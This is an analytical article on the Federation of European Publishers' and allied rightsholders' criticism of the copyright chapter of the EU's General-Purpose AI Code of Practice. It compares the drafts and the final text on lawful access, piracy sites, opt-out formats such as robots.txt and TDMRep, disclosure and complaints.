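# The Federation of European Publishers' criticism of the copyright chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

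## The AI Act's copyright duties, the publishers' expectations and the first draft, to December 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they meet certain duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The duties fall on providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on the EU market. These models can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Independent experts wrote three drafts before the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, and one of its three chapters deals with copyright. The Federation of European Publishers (FEP), which represents book publishers, objected to the second and third drafts and the final text, each time jointly with other organisations of rightsholders, meaning authors, performers, publishers,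 producers and other holders of copyright or related rights.

FEP's members are 31 national associations of publishers of books, learned journals and educational materials, according to the Frankfurt book fair's *Federation of European Publishers*. FEP dates from 1967 and has a Brussels office run by its director, Anne Bergman-Tahon, according to its *About FEP*. The office advises the national associations on copyright law and negotiates for them with the EU institutions on legislation, regulation and taxation, according to *FEP –Federation of European Publishers* by the book-fair network Aldus.

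### When a company may copy a book to train a model

Training a model on books involves copying them, which requires the rightsholder's permission unless the law makes an exception. *Recital 105* of the AI Act repeats this rule. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They carry persuasive weight but may not be binding, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Clash of the titans*. The relevant exception, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of material.

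*First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Bristows, describes two conditions that limit the text and data mining exception. Whoever mines a work must have lawful access to it, for example through a subscription or an open website, and the rightsholder must not have reserved the right to mine it. Lawyers call this a rights reservation, but it is more commonly known as an opt-out. Once a publisher has opted out, a provider needs a licence, though the opt-out does not affect mining for scientific research.

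How to opt out was less clear. Article 4(3) of the directive requires an opt-out to be made in "an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for works publicly available online, and recital 18 mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. A court in Hamburg had suggested that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. Lawyers at Bristows were doubtful, because software can easily read such terms but has more difficulty working out exactly what they mean.

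Whether an unlicensed copy of a novel in a training set is lawful depends on where the file came from and whether an opt-out was in place. The provider can know both facts, but the publisher usually can't, and without them it has little evidence to take to court.

### The two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act leaves the exception as it was and adds two duties for GPAI providers. They came late, in the last stage of negotiations on the Act, according to an opinion by the European Copyright Society (2025), and they are short. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives them in two points of a single paragraph:

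- Under point (c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular must identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers.

Under Recital 107, the summary should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, "to exercise and enforce their rights under ...". FEP and its allies later judged the whole code by this phrase, but the legislators attached it to the summary in point (d). The code's copyright chapter concerns the policy in point (c), for which Recital 107 sets no such aim. One can still argue that a copyright policy is of little use if no rightsholder can check it, but that is an argument about what the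 Act needs in order to work, and the recital alone doesn't settle it.

The legislators also limited how much detail anyone could expect. Recital 107 calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets, and suggests listing the main data collections. Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has met the two duties but does not go through the training data work by work. The recital leaves the enforcement of copyright law untouched, so a publisher can sue a provider whatever the AI Office thinks of its policy.

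### Why there is a code, and who wrote it

Because a duty to "put in place a policy" gives companies very little guidance on what to do, the Act provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes. It also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2025, when the GPAI duties began to apply.

The AI Office organised the work and appointed independent experts to lead it, as the Commission announced in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Lacourt (2024) reports in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the process opened on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, who then divided into four working groups. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert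 co-chaired the first group, which covered transparency and copyright. A public consultation received nearly 430 submissions before the first draft.

Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants did not. The first was on 23 October. The basis for this is in the Act's *Recital 116*, under which all GPAI providers could be invited to help draw up codes, while the AI Office could consult civil society and other stakeholders "where appropriate". Rightsholders sat in the working group and could comment on every draft, but the code was primarily for the companies that would sign it.

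No company has to sign the code. Providers that sign may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it, while others must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty. The law firm Freshfields called the arrangement a "comply or explain" mechanism in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) and expected the finished code to heavily influence how the Commission would read the Act. It also thought the code might define the "industry standards" for respecting opt-outs. If so, a weak copyright chapter could hurt publishers even in their dealings with providers that hadn't signed, because it would become the ordinary measure of what any provider owes them.

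### What FEP wanted before there was a draft

The Federation of European Publishers had set out its position on training data in June 2023, when the European Parliament voted on its version of the Act. In its press release *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, it said that a mere "detailed summary" would not let rightsholders protect their rights. Its president, Ricardo Levi, asked for access to the detailed list of books and articles that each provider had used, including where it had collected them.

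The legislators did not grant this, and the final Act requires only a fairly general summary. Yet FEP, again speaking alone, welcomed the deal in February 2024, when the ambassadors of the member states approved it. Its *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act* described the transparency duty as essential for publishers to enforce their rights and to make sure that nobody had used their works illegally. FEP also expected the duty to complement the opt-out and support licensing. It complained that AI had developed by "using copyright-protected works illegally" and without paying for them. The statement gave no cases or figures, and under the TDM exception the lack of payment does not by itself make the copying illegal. FEP had accepted a summary that it had thought too weak eight months earlier, and its hopes for the duty now depended on how the Commission would put the Act into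 practice.

FEP and 23 other organisations wrote about this to the Parliament, the incoming Commission and the member states on 29 October 2024. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Creators and rightholders organisations call for a meaningful implementation* (2024) lists the signatories, which included organisations of journalists, composers, film producers, record companies and scientific publishers. In the letter, which the independent music companies' association IMPALA published as *Joint Letter of Creators and Rightholders Organisations* (2024), they accused generative AI companies of taking their content without authorisation "on an industrial scale". They asked that both duties, the summary and the copyright policy, "be made meaningful", and wrote that "these measures" should enable rightsholders to exercise and enforce their rights. Recital 107 gives that aim to the summary, and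 the signatories extended it to the policy.

The letter contains no concrete proposals and does not specify which opt-out formats providers should honour or how detailed a summary should be. FEP's own announcement the next day, *Cultural Creators Industries call on meaningful implementation of the AI Act*, was a little sharper. FEP wrote that the EU must not "facilitate circumvention by GPAI providers" and that proper transparency about training data was "paramount".

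### The copyright rules in the first draft

Two weeks later, on 14 November, the chairs presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which they described as light in detail and open to change. In the preamble they noted that adherence would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and that the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place. The draft contained three measures on copyright, each with several sub-measures. Some of these committed signatories to act ("Signatories will"), while others only encouraged them to, and this difference often determined how much a publisher could expect.

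Signatories would first have to write an internal copyright policy, apply it over the whole life of the model and make named parts of the organisation responsible for it. A company that only modified or fine-tuned an existing model would be responsible for that modification alone.

Before contracting with a supplier for a dataset, signatories would carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence". They were encouraged, but not required, to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. Because the check was tied to a contract, it would not have applied to a company that downloaded a free collection of texts without signing one. The general commitment to lawful access and opt-outs would still have applied, but with no procedure for carrying it out.

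Under the draft, signatories other than small and medium-sized companies would also take reasonable measures against the risk that systems built on their models generate infringing output. The chairs encouraged them to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it can reproduce parts of it, and to require business customers by contract to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works.

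The draft contained two levels of commitment on opt-outs. Signatories would use only crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) that obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells named crawlers which pages to stay away from. For every other machine-readable opt-out, they promised "best efforts in accordance with widely used industry standards". This second level mattered to FEP because it has promoted its preferred format, the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), and because robots.txt has limits that became a main theme of the later protests. Bristows doubted that any widely used standards existed. If none did, a provider could say that almost any newer format was not yet widely used. The chairs seem to have seen this problem, because they also had signatories, except smaller companies, join talks with rightsholders on common standards whenever the Commission invited them.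 Signatories that ran a search engine would also ensure that blocking crawlers through robots.txt did not make a site harder to find in that search engine.

Signatories would take "reasonable measures" to exclude pirated sources from their crawling, for example by skipping the sites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. FEP had complained in 2023 that developers obtained works "even through illegal websites". The wording again covered only part of the problem, because a company can also obtain pirated books without crawling, as a ready-made dataset.

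Finally, on transparency, signatories would publish how they identify and respect opt-outs, including the names of all the crawlers they use for model development. The chairs encouraged them to name a contact point for rightsholders and to accept complaints from rightsholders and collecting societies. Freshfields correctly described the contact point as new compared with the Act, but wrongly called it a requirement. Signatories would give information about data sources, and about authorisations to use protected content, only to the AI Office and only when it asked.

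Under these rules a publisher could have learned which crawlers to block and how a provider claimed to treat opt-outs, but not whether the provider had used a particular book. The AI Office might have seen the list of sources, but the Act does not expect it to examine individual works. The public summary was the remaining possible source of that information, but the draft did not deal with it. The draft covered only the policy duty in point (c), as Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* points out, while the AI Office prepared the template for the summary separately. Rightsholders therefore had to comment on a document that left out what FEP had asked for most insistently since 2023.

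### The reactions, and what FEP answered

Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft. The working groups met in the week of 18 November, and written comments were due on 28 November. The chairs received 354 written comments, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

The fullest public account of the copyright discussion comes from COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and often disagrees with publishers. *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that civil society organisations and several rightsholder representatives criticised the focus on robots.txt at the working group's meeting. COMMUNIA agreed, and wanted providers to honour several kinds of machine-readable opt-out to the same standard. It does not name the rightsholder organisations that spoke,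 so it is unclear whether FEP was one of them.

Providers and civil society groups objected to the rule on output, arguing that point (c) obliges only the provider of a model to have a policy and does not extend to the systems that others build with it. COMMUNIA added that similar output need not infringe copyright, since a user may be quoting or writing a parody. It also wanted the Watch List removed because the list rests on reports from stakeholders and contains no findings that a site has broken the law. That description is fair, but it is a better reason to replace the list with a sounder source than to remove it altogether.

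The draft did not explain what a provider must do after receiving an opt-out. On this point, COMMUNIA's position would have helped publishers. In its reply to the AI Office's survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), COMMUNIA asked providers to use their best efforts to remove every copy of the work from their training data, wherever it came from. It did not ask them to remove works from models they had already trained, which it considered technically impossible.

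FEP is not known to have published its own response to the first draft. The survey form promised confidentiality, though organisations could publish their replies, as COMMUNIA did. The only known evidence of a response comes indirectly from a joint letter of January 2025, in which the rightsholders' coalition wrote that it had commented on this draft.

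## The second and third drafts and the joint protests, December 2024 to March 2025

The chairs presented the second draft on 19 December 2024 and took written comments until 15 January. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained eleven measures on copyright. Each came with "key performance indicators", mostly documents a provider could produce to show that it had done what it promised. The chairs had removed the Commission's Watch List of piracy sites and the contractual duties for business customers. They had also softened the rule on search engines, so providers were only "encouraged" to make sure that blocking an AI crawler did not make a site harder to find.

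The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), its copyright section kept the core measures "in a simplified and clearer form". The chairs cut the eleven measures to six and dropped the separate indicators, though a few survived inside the measures. The introductory note by Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, shows where everything went:

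| Third draft | Second draft | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I.2.1 | 2.1, 2.2 | The copyright policy and its public summary |
| I.2.2, I.2.3 | 2.4 to 2.8 | Web crawling: lawful access, piracy sites, opt-outs |
| I.2.4 | 2.3 | Data that the provider did not crawl itself |
| I.2.5 | 2.9, 2.10 | Infringing output |
| I.2.6 | 2.11 | Contact point and complaints |

On output, a promise of "best efforts" to prevent overfitting became "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises works and repeatedly reproduces them. The rightsholders' joint protests did not address this change. The new copyright section also dropped the statement that the duty applies wherever training takes place. The coalition asked for the code to make this clear, and Recital 106 of the AI Act supports this position.

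### Who signed which protest

FEP signed two joint texts in these months. The first was a letter of 27 January to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025) reports 15 signatories, but *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (IMPALA, 2025) lists 16. Most represent publishers, film producers or music companies.

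Organisations representing authors, journalists and performers at first sent letters that FEP did not sign. Fifteen of them sent one on 17 February, which appears in the European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025). Three federations of writers, translators and journalists sent another, CEATL, EFJ and EWC's *Not fit for purpose* (2025), on 21 March.

The two groups joined together on 28 March. The European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) lists 39 organisations, including all 16 from January and 14 of the 15 from February. The European Publishers Council, a group of media company heads distinct from FEP, signed both joint texts and also submitted its own response. The objections that follow are the coalition's and cannot be credited to FEP alone. In both joint texts, the signatories also demanded a better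 template for the training-data summary.

### Lawful access and the piracy list

Under the second draft, providers would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" the lawful access that the TDM exception requires. The January coalition objected that the directive makes lawful access a condition, so efforts to ensure it are not enough. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, one of the coalition's 16 members, told Kroet in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft* that copyright law creates "an obligation of results".

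COMMUNIA, the public-domain association, criticized the same sentence for the opposite reason, that it could demand too much of providers. Its paper *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) argued that a provider arguably meets the directive's lawful access condition simply by not using illegal means to reach a work. A duty to "ensure" lawful access would then go beyond the directive, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "lawful access" means.

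In the third draft, the chairs replaced the sentence with two narrower duties for crawling. Providers would not circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls, and they would make "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy domains. A domain counted as a piracy domain only if it infringed copyright "on a commercial scale", had no substantial legitimate use, and was "recognised as such by courts or public authorities" in the EU or the European Economic Area. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, and Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested it might be an improvement. The coalition thought the new wording was worse, because a provider could now satisfy the lawful-access requirement by respecting paywalls and trying to avoid a "narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites".

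The coalition was right that effort is no defence, since the exception doesn't cover a novel copied from a pirate site, however hard the provider tried to avoid such sites. But neither draft could change this. The third draft's recitals leave copyright law unchanged, and Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out that a provider could follow the code and still fail to comply with copyright law. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy to comply with that law, and such a policy normally consists of steps a company commits to take. The claim that the draft "contravenes EU law" therefore goes too far.

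The complaint about the piracy list is stronger. A pirate library that no European court or authority had yet recognised would have fallen outside the measure, even if every publisher knew of it. The second draft's wording, "widely known websites", would have covered it. CEATL, EFJ and EWC added that most piracy sites for books claim to be non-commercial, so a provider could also argue that they do not operate on a "commercial scale". *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* (Meyer, 2025) reports that evidence in an American lawsuit had just revealed that Meta knowingly trained models on LibGen, a library of pirated books.

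### Datasets from third parties

Under the second draft, providers that acquired a private dataset would try to obtain assurances from the supplier about copyright, including lawful access, and would check whether these were plausible. Where assurances were lacking, especially for public datasets, providers would assess the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. The January letter warns that providers could be "wrongly exonerated from copyright liability on the back of flimsy warranties". This objection was weak because it left out the plausibility check and the sampling, and because the draft was expressly without prejudice to copyright law, so a supplier's promise could not have exonerated anyone.

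By March the objection had become strong, because the chairs had removed nearly everything the January letter had not mentioned. Providers would now make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" only about whether the crawlers that had collected the data obeyed robots.txt. Checking the supplier's website might be enough. The measure did not cover lawful access, other kinds of opt-out, or what to do if the crawlers had not obeyed robots.txt.

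A company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books has not crawled anything, so the duty to avoid piracy domains does not apply and the question about robots.txt is irrelevant. But the company still copies every book, and the TDM exception requires lawful access for each copy. A copyright policy with no step for this case omits one of the most obvious ways to infringe.

Critics with quite different aims saw the same gap. The Brussels think tank Bruegel wanted fewer restrictions on training, but its *A planned code of practice* (2025) lists the lenient treatment of third-party data among the ways to "bypass" the copyright measures. COMMUNIA objected in its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the opt-out measures stopped at web crawling. In both drafts the chairs ruled out a work-by-work check, which fits the limited review the Act provides for. This is a good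 answer to CEATL, EFJ and EWC, who wanted providers to clear the rights for each work, but it doesn't explain why the chairs gave up random samples.

### The preference for robots.txt

Like the first draft, both drafts committed providers to obey robots.txt without qualification, but to make only "best efforts" to comply with opt-outs in other machine-readable formats. In the third draft, the chairs also narrowed the formats that counted. A format had to either come from a cross-industry standard-setting process or be state of the art, "widely adopted by rightsholders" and "generally agreed" in future EU-level talks that would include AI companies. Those talks had not yet produced anything, so a provider could have argued that no format qualified by the second route.

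The coalition argued in January that neither the Copyright Directive nor the AI Act limits the technology a rightsholder may use. It added that site owners have to block crawlers one by one in robots.txt, and that the file does not work for all rightsholders. It wanted the chairs to leave out robots.txt or, failing that, to make clear that it was "only one possible tool".

The law supports the second request, since the directive calls for an opt-out in an "appropriate manner" and Slaughter and May describe the duty to respect one as absolute. The chairs had already largely met this request, because both drafts preserved the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. The first request had no basis in the law and would have removed the only unqualified commitment on opt-outs that publishers had. The March statement also exaggerates when it describes other methods as "ignored or treated as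 optional", because best efforts are still a duty, though a weaker one.

According to COMMUNIA, the chair defended the ranking in January by saying that robots.txt was the only solution in large-scale use, and so the only one providers could fully commit to. After the third draft, the chairs argued that the code could mandate only opt-outs based on an international standard. COMMUNIA found this unconvincing because the directive calls for machine readability and does not mention standards. The chairs' argument is weak as a reading of the law but stronger on practical grounds, since no company can promise to detect every format that someone may invent. Bruegel noted that protocols vary widely and are not standardised.

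Rightsholders disagreed about robots.txt. STM (2025), the academic publishers' association and a member of the coalition, recommends it in technical guidance as a widely respected de facto standard. The European Publishers Council's *EPC submits its response to the Third Draft* (2025) describes it as "frequently ignored or circumvented" and reports a rise of over 40% in AI bots bypassing it between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. This is a serious complaint about crawlers, but it gives little support to the case for other formats, since crawlers that ignore robots.txt can ignore those too.

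### An extract on a bookseller's website

Robots.txt is a particular problem for book publishers because much of their text is on websites they do not run. The *TDM Reservation Protocol Working Pad*, written by the group behind FEP's preferred opt-out format, TDMRep, uses this problem as its first practical example. The bookselling site ePagine offers free extracts from the ebooks it sells, and crawlers can easily fetch these extracts.

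A publisher that wants to keep such an extract out of AI training cannot edit the bookseller's robots.txt. An opt-out on the publisher's own website doesn't help either, because a crawler visiting the bookseller's site won't encounter it. The bookseller would have to list each unwanted crawler by name and keep the list up to date. EDRLab's *TDMRep* warns that there may be thousands of crawlers, some without a name of their own. The bookseller may also not want to block them, because it depends on customers finding it online. According to CEATL, EFJ and EWC, German public broadcasters decided against opting out through robots.txt because they feared losing visibility.

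TDMRep works with a simple value, which Le Meur (2024), in *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, defines as 1 if the mining rights are reserved and 0 if they are not. A link to licence terms can go with it. The value addresses everyone who mines, so nobody has to name crawlers. It can stand in four kinds of place:

- in a file on the web server, for a whole site or some of its folders;
- in the header that the server sends along with each page or file;
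- in the code of a web page;
- inside an EPUB or PDF file.

A crawler that follows TDMRep checks them in this order, and a later value overrides an earlier one. If the extract is an EPUB file, the publisher can write the opt-out, a value of 1, into it before delivery, and the crawler will find it whatever the bookseller does. If the extract is a web page, as on ePagine, the bookseller controls the three remaining places. The publisher can still send its opt-out in ONIX, the standard format for passing book data to retailers, but the bookseller has to copy it to the page.

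All of this also depends on the crawler looking for the value, which the third draft did not firmly require of providers. TDMRep came from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, but Le Meur's specification states that it is "not a W3C Standard". In 2022, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe wrote to the group that he couldn't see how to ask anyone to implement such a document (Rosenthol, 2022). Many publishers use the protocol, and EDRLab, which co-chaired the group, reports that 143 of the top 250 French websites do. Among AI companies, EDRLab found only indirect use, through a Spawning AI tool that Stability AI and others had adopted.

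FEP was arguing for the status of TDMRep, a tool it had helped to launch, as well as for publishers' freedom to choose. Its director, Anne Bergman-Tahon, was among the five people who supported the creation of the TDMRep group in January 2021, according to the launch notice by W3C (2021). FEP's *TDM opt-out protocol* encourages publishers to adopt TDMRep so that it "may become a de facto standard". Neither joint text names the protocol, but it would have gained if the chairs had put all machine-readable formats on the same level. This interest does not weaken FEP's legal argument.

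### Lighter duties for small companies

Seven of the second draft's sixteen indicators did not apply to small and medium-sized companies. For example, these companies did not have to document how they had ensured lawful access, document which piracy sites they had excluded, or accept complaints from rightsholders. The January coalition answered that small companies "do not enjoy derogations from copyright law" and that size could not excuse them from having a copyright policy.

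Both statements are correct, but the draft did not contradict them. Small companies would still have had to write a policy, respect robots.txt and make efforts to secure lawful access. Apart from the exemption from complaints, the chairs spared them only paperwork. The chairs could cite Recital 109 of the Act, which calls for "simplified ways of compliance" for such companies, without prejudice to copyright law. The coalition itself conceded that size could affect how a company fulfils its duties.

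The third draft removed the exemptions along with the indicators. It left a recital on proportionality and a complaints channel that companies of every size would have to provide. The March statement no longer raises the issue of exemptions. But CEATL, EFJ and EWC still protested against privileges for small companies a week before they joined FEP in the broader coalition.

### Disclosing how opt-outs are respected

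Under the second draft, providers would publish a summary of their copyright policy and "adequate information" on how they respected opt-outs, including the names of all their crawlers. Their policy would also list the other opt-out formats they honoured and when they began honouring each one. Under the third draft, they were only "encouraged" to publish the summary. They would no longer have to publish information on opt-outs, but would take "reasonable measures to enable affected rightsholders to obtain information" about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs, for example by publishing it.

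According to the March statement, the draft "removes entirely the requirements to demonstrate transparency" about opt-outs. This is wrong, because the draft kept a duty to help rightsholders get the information. COMMUNIA, which also wanted the stronger commitment restored, more accurately described the change as a "milder commitment".

The Act requires only one public document about training, the summary of training content, so the coalition could not claim publication of the policy as a legal right. COMMUNIA accepted this but argued that a code may add commitments that help the Act to work. By contrast, Boniface de Champris of the technology industry lobby group CCIA told Kroet that the third draft still contained "far-ranging obligations" on copyright and transparency that would threaten trade secrets. Publishing a crawler's name would hardly do so, though disclosing some training data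 might. Site owners need the name to block a crawler in robots.txt, so once the chairs had made robots.txt the main way to opt out, they had good reason to insist that providers publish the names.

### Complaints without a duty to resolve them

The second draft let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of "their specific works" in training, and required larger providers to have an internal process "to adequately handle" complaints. The third draft limited complaints to breaches of the code's own copyright commitments, removed the process for handling them, and let providers refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The coalition called the result "an empty gesture".

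With this change, a publisher could still have complained that a provider's crawler ignored robots.txt, but a complaint that the provider had trained on a particular novel without permission would no longer have been enough by itself. In the draft's favour, collecting societies could now complain on behalf of their members, and infringement disputes belong in court anyway. The Act does not mention complaints, so the coalition was asking for more than the law requires. But a complaints channel is of limited use if nobody has to reply, and the coalition was asking for little more than the chairs had proposed in December.

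### "No code would be better"

The March statement ends with the claim that "no Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". Gammeltoft had raised the same question on the day the draft came out. The reasoning is that the law would stay as strict as it is without a code, while a weak code approved by the Commission would become the accepted measure of compliance.

The coalition did not discuss what publishers would lose without the code. The draft included a firm commitment on robots.txt, a contact point and some information about crawlers, none of which the Act spells out. If no adequate code existed, the Act allowed the Commission to set its own rules, but these might not have been stricter, given the pressure for weaker copyright measures. Bruegel, for example, saw "no economic need" for the copyright measures apart from the one on output, though it mainly objected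 to EU copyright law itself, which it wanted to revise.

Officials involved in the drafting had told Kroet in January that the rules had to be abstract to fit many sectors, from music to text. That explains vague wording, but not the cuts made in March. When Meyer asked the Commission about the joint statement, it replied that the code was a compromise and that it would review the final draft before deciding whether to approve it.

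## The final text and its rejection by the coalition, April to July 2025

The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final code. Kroet's *'Thank you for the copyright'* (2025) reported that the Commission had received many requests to extend the consultation. Copyright was part of the problem, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, because neither AI developers nor the creative industries were comfortable with the drafts. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, had said in February that his company would not sign the text as it then stood, and in April the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code.

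The creative industries ran their own campaign, "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture". Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, hosted an event for it on 20 May. Anne-Sylvie Bameule of the French publishing house Actes Sud said there that "fake AI transparency as currently proposed by the European Commission" would let AI companies go on stealing millions of books. Jesús Badenes del Río, head of the book division of Spain's Planeta, asked for "strong and full transparency requirements about all works used".

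The two speakers were prominent publishers, and their words can't be taken as FEP's position. Publishers Weekly described both as members of FEP, but FEP's members are national associations, and IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025) presents them as representing a broad coalition. Neither is quoted on any measure in the copyright section. They wanted to know which works providers had used, which was a matter for the training-data summary, not the code. A German open letter to Virkkunen, which reached 10,000 signatures that week, began with the same demand.

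### The code and copyright law

The Commission published the final text on 10 July. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard) sets out five copyright measures, one fewer than in March. The two joint protests had raised six objections. The March draft had already settled one, the January objection to exemptions for small companies. The final text largely met two others, on disclosure and complaints, and partly met two more, on lawful access and opt-out formats. It left publishers with less than before on the sixth, third-party datasets.

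They also added a recital stating that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Signatories remain responsible for checking that their policy complies with a member state's copyright law before they copy anything there. Signatories also acknowledge that copyright rests on prior consent unless an exception applies. In March the coalition had wanted the code to persuade providers to seek authorisation first. The final text includes the principle of prior consent in a recital, but no measure requires providers to ask for a licence.

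The new recital refutes what remained of the charge that the code violates copyright law, because a signatory that copies a pirated novel can't use the code as a defence. It doesn't resolve the coalition's other complaint, that a provider can satisfy the AI Act with a policy that overlooks obvious infringements. The courts can still punish the copying, but only if a publisher finds out about it.

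The coalition had also asked for a clear statement that the duties apply wherever a company trains its model. Measure 1.1 suggests this by covering every model that a signatory places on the EU market, but the chapter does not mention the place of training.

### The measures one by one

Signatories commit not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls when they crawl the web, and to exclude piracy sites. Under the March draft, they would only have had to make "reasonable efforts" to exclude these sites. The chairs also changed the stated purpose of the two commitments from "to ensure" lawful access to "to help ensure" it. This answers the coalition's complaint that a provider could meet the legal condition of lawful access simply by fulfilling them.

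The definition of a piracy site improved only slightly. The final text dropped the requirement that the site have no substantial legitimate use, but a court or public authority in the EU or the European Economic Area must have recognised the site as infringing copyright "persistently and repeatedly" and on a commercial scale. In late July, the European Writers' Council objected in *EWC's Position* (2025) that non-commercial piracy sites now seem to be "permitted". The TDM exception still doesn't cover copies from such sites, so they are not permitted, but a signatory that crawls one does not break this commitment. In *Final AI Code of Practice Published*, Culture Action Europe also asks whether only sites on the official lists will count as piracy sites.

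Robots.txt is still the only opt-out format that the chapter names. For other machine-readable formats, the chairs replaced "best efforts" with a plain commitment to identify and comply with them. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed this as a change COMMUNIA had called for, and noted that rightsholders had also opposed the weaker rule. But the commitment covers a format only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level talks, which had not yet taken place.

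The final text made a firmer commitment on opt-out formats but set a harder test for TDMRep, the format that FEP promotes. Under the March draft, a format could qualify if it had "resulted from a cross-industry standard-setting process", and TDMRep's supporters might have argued that their W3C group was one. The final text required a standards organisation to have adopted the format, and W3C had not adopted TDMRep as a standard. The remaining route was through talks, and the Commission was consulting on opt-out formats by December, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

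The chairs had some reason to insist on agreement. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), notes that rightsholders had not settled on a single replacement for robots.txt and mentions six other available standards. In the meantime, however, publishers had a firm commitment only on robots.txt.

The final text dropped the measure on third-party datasets. According to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary session that the experts were considering dropping it because every group of stakeholders had criticised it. The only remaining text on the subject is a sentence stating that copyright law still applies to content that others have scraped and signatories use for training. The experts deleted the March version, which the coalition had complained was too weak, instead of strengthening it. Publishers lost little, since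 that version only required a question about robots.txt. But the final chapter requires no specific step from a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books, so the coalition's objection is even stronger than it was in March.

The experts gave the coalition a stronger commitment on disclosure than the March draft had contained. Signatories must let rightsholders obtain information about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs "by making public such information", and must offer automatic notice of updates. The March draft had mentioned publication only as one example of how signatories might provide the information. Slaughter and May and Culture Action Europe both read the final text as requiring publication. COMMUNIA's statement that the final version left behind "all public disclosure commitments" is accurate only for the summary of the copyright policy, which the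 code still just encourages signatories to publish.

Publishers also gained protection against infringing output, which the joint protests had not dealt with. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way. The March draft had covered only repeated infringement, and only through "reasonable efforts" against memorisation. According to COMMUNIA, the chair told the plenary that "memorisation" has no legal definition. The March draft had also exempted providers of open-source models from prohibiting infringing uses, but the final text requires them to warn users that such uses are prohibited.

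The final text now requires signatories to act on complaints within a reasonable time and "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner". They may reject a complaint only if it is clearly baseless or if they have already answered the same complaint from the same rightsholder. The coalition's phrase "an empty gesture" no longer fits. But a complaint must still concern a breach of the copyright chapter, so a publisher who discovers an unlicensed novel in a training set may still have to go to court. Companies of every size must accept complaints, and the recital on small companies affects only commitments that call for proportionate measures.

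| Disputed point | First draft, Nov. 2024 | Second draft, Dec. 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | General commitment | Reasonable efforts to ensure it | Respect paywalls | Respect paywalls |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures; Watch List as example | "Widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts; officially recognised sites | Firm duty; officially recognised sites |
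| Third-party datasets | Due diligence before contracts | Assurances, plausibility check, samples | Ask about robots.txt | No measure |
| Opt-outs beyond robots.txt | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts; standardised or agreed formats | Firm duty; standardised or agreed formats |
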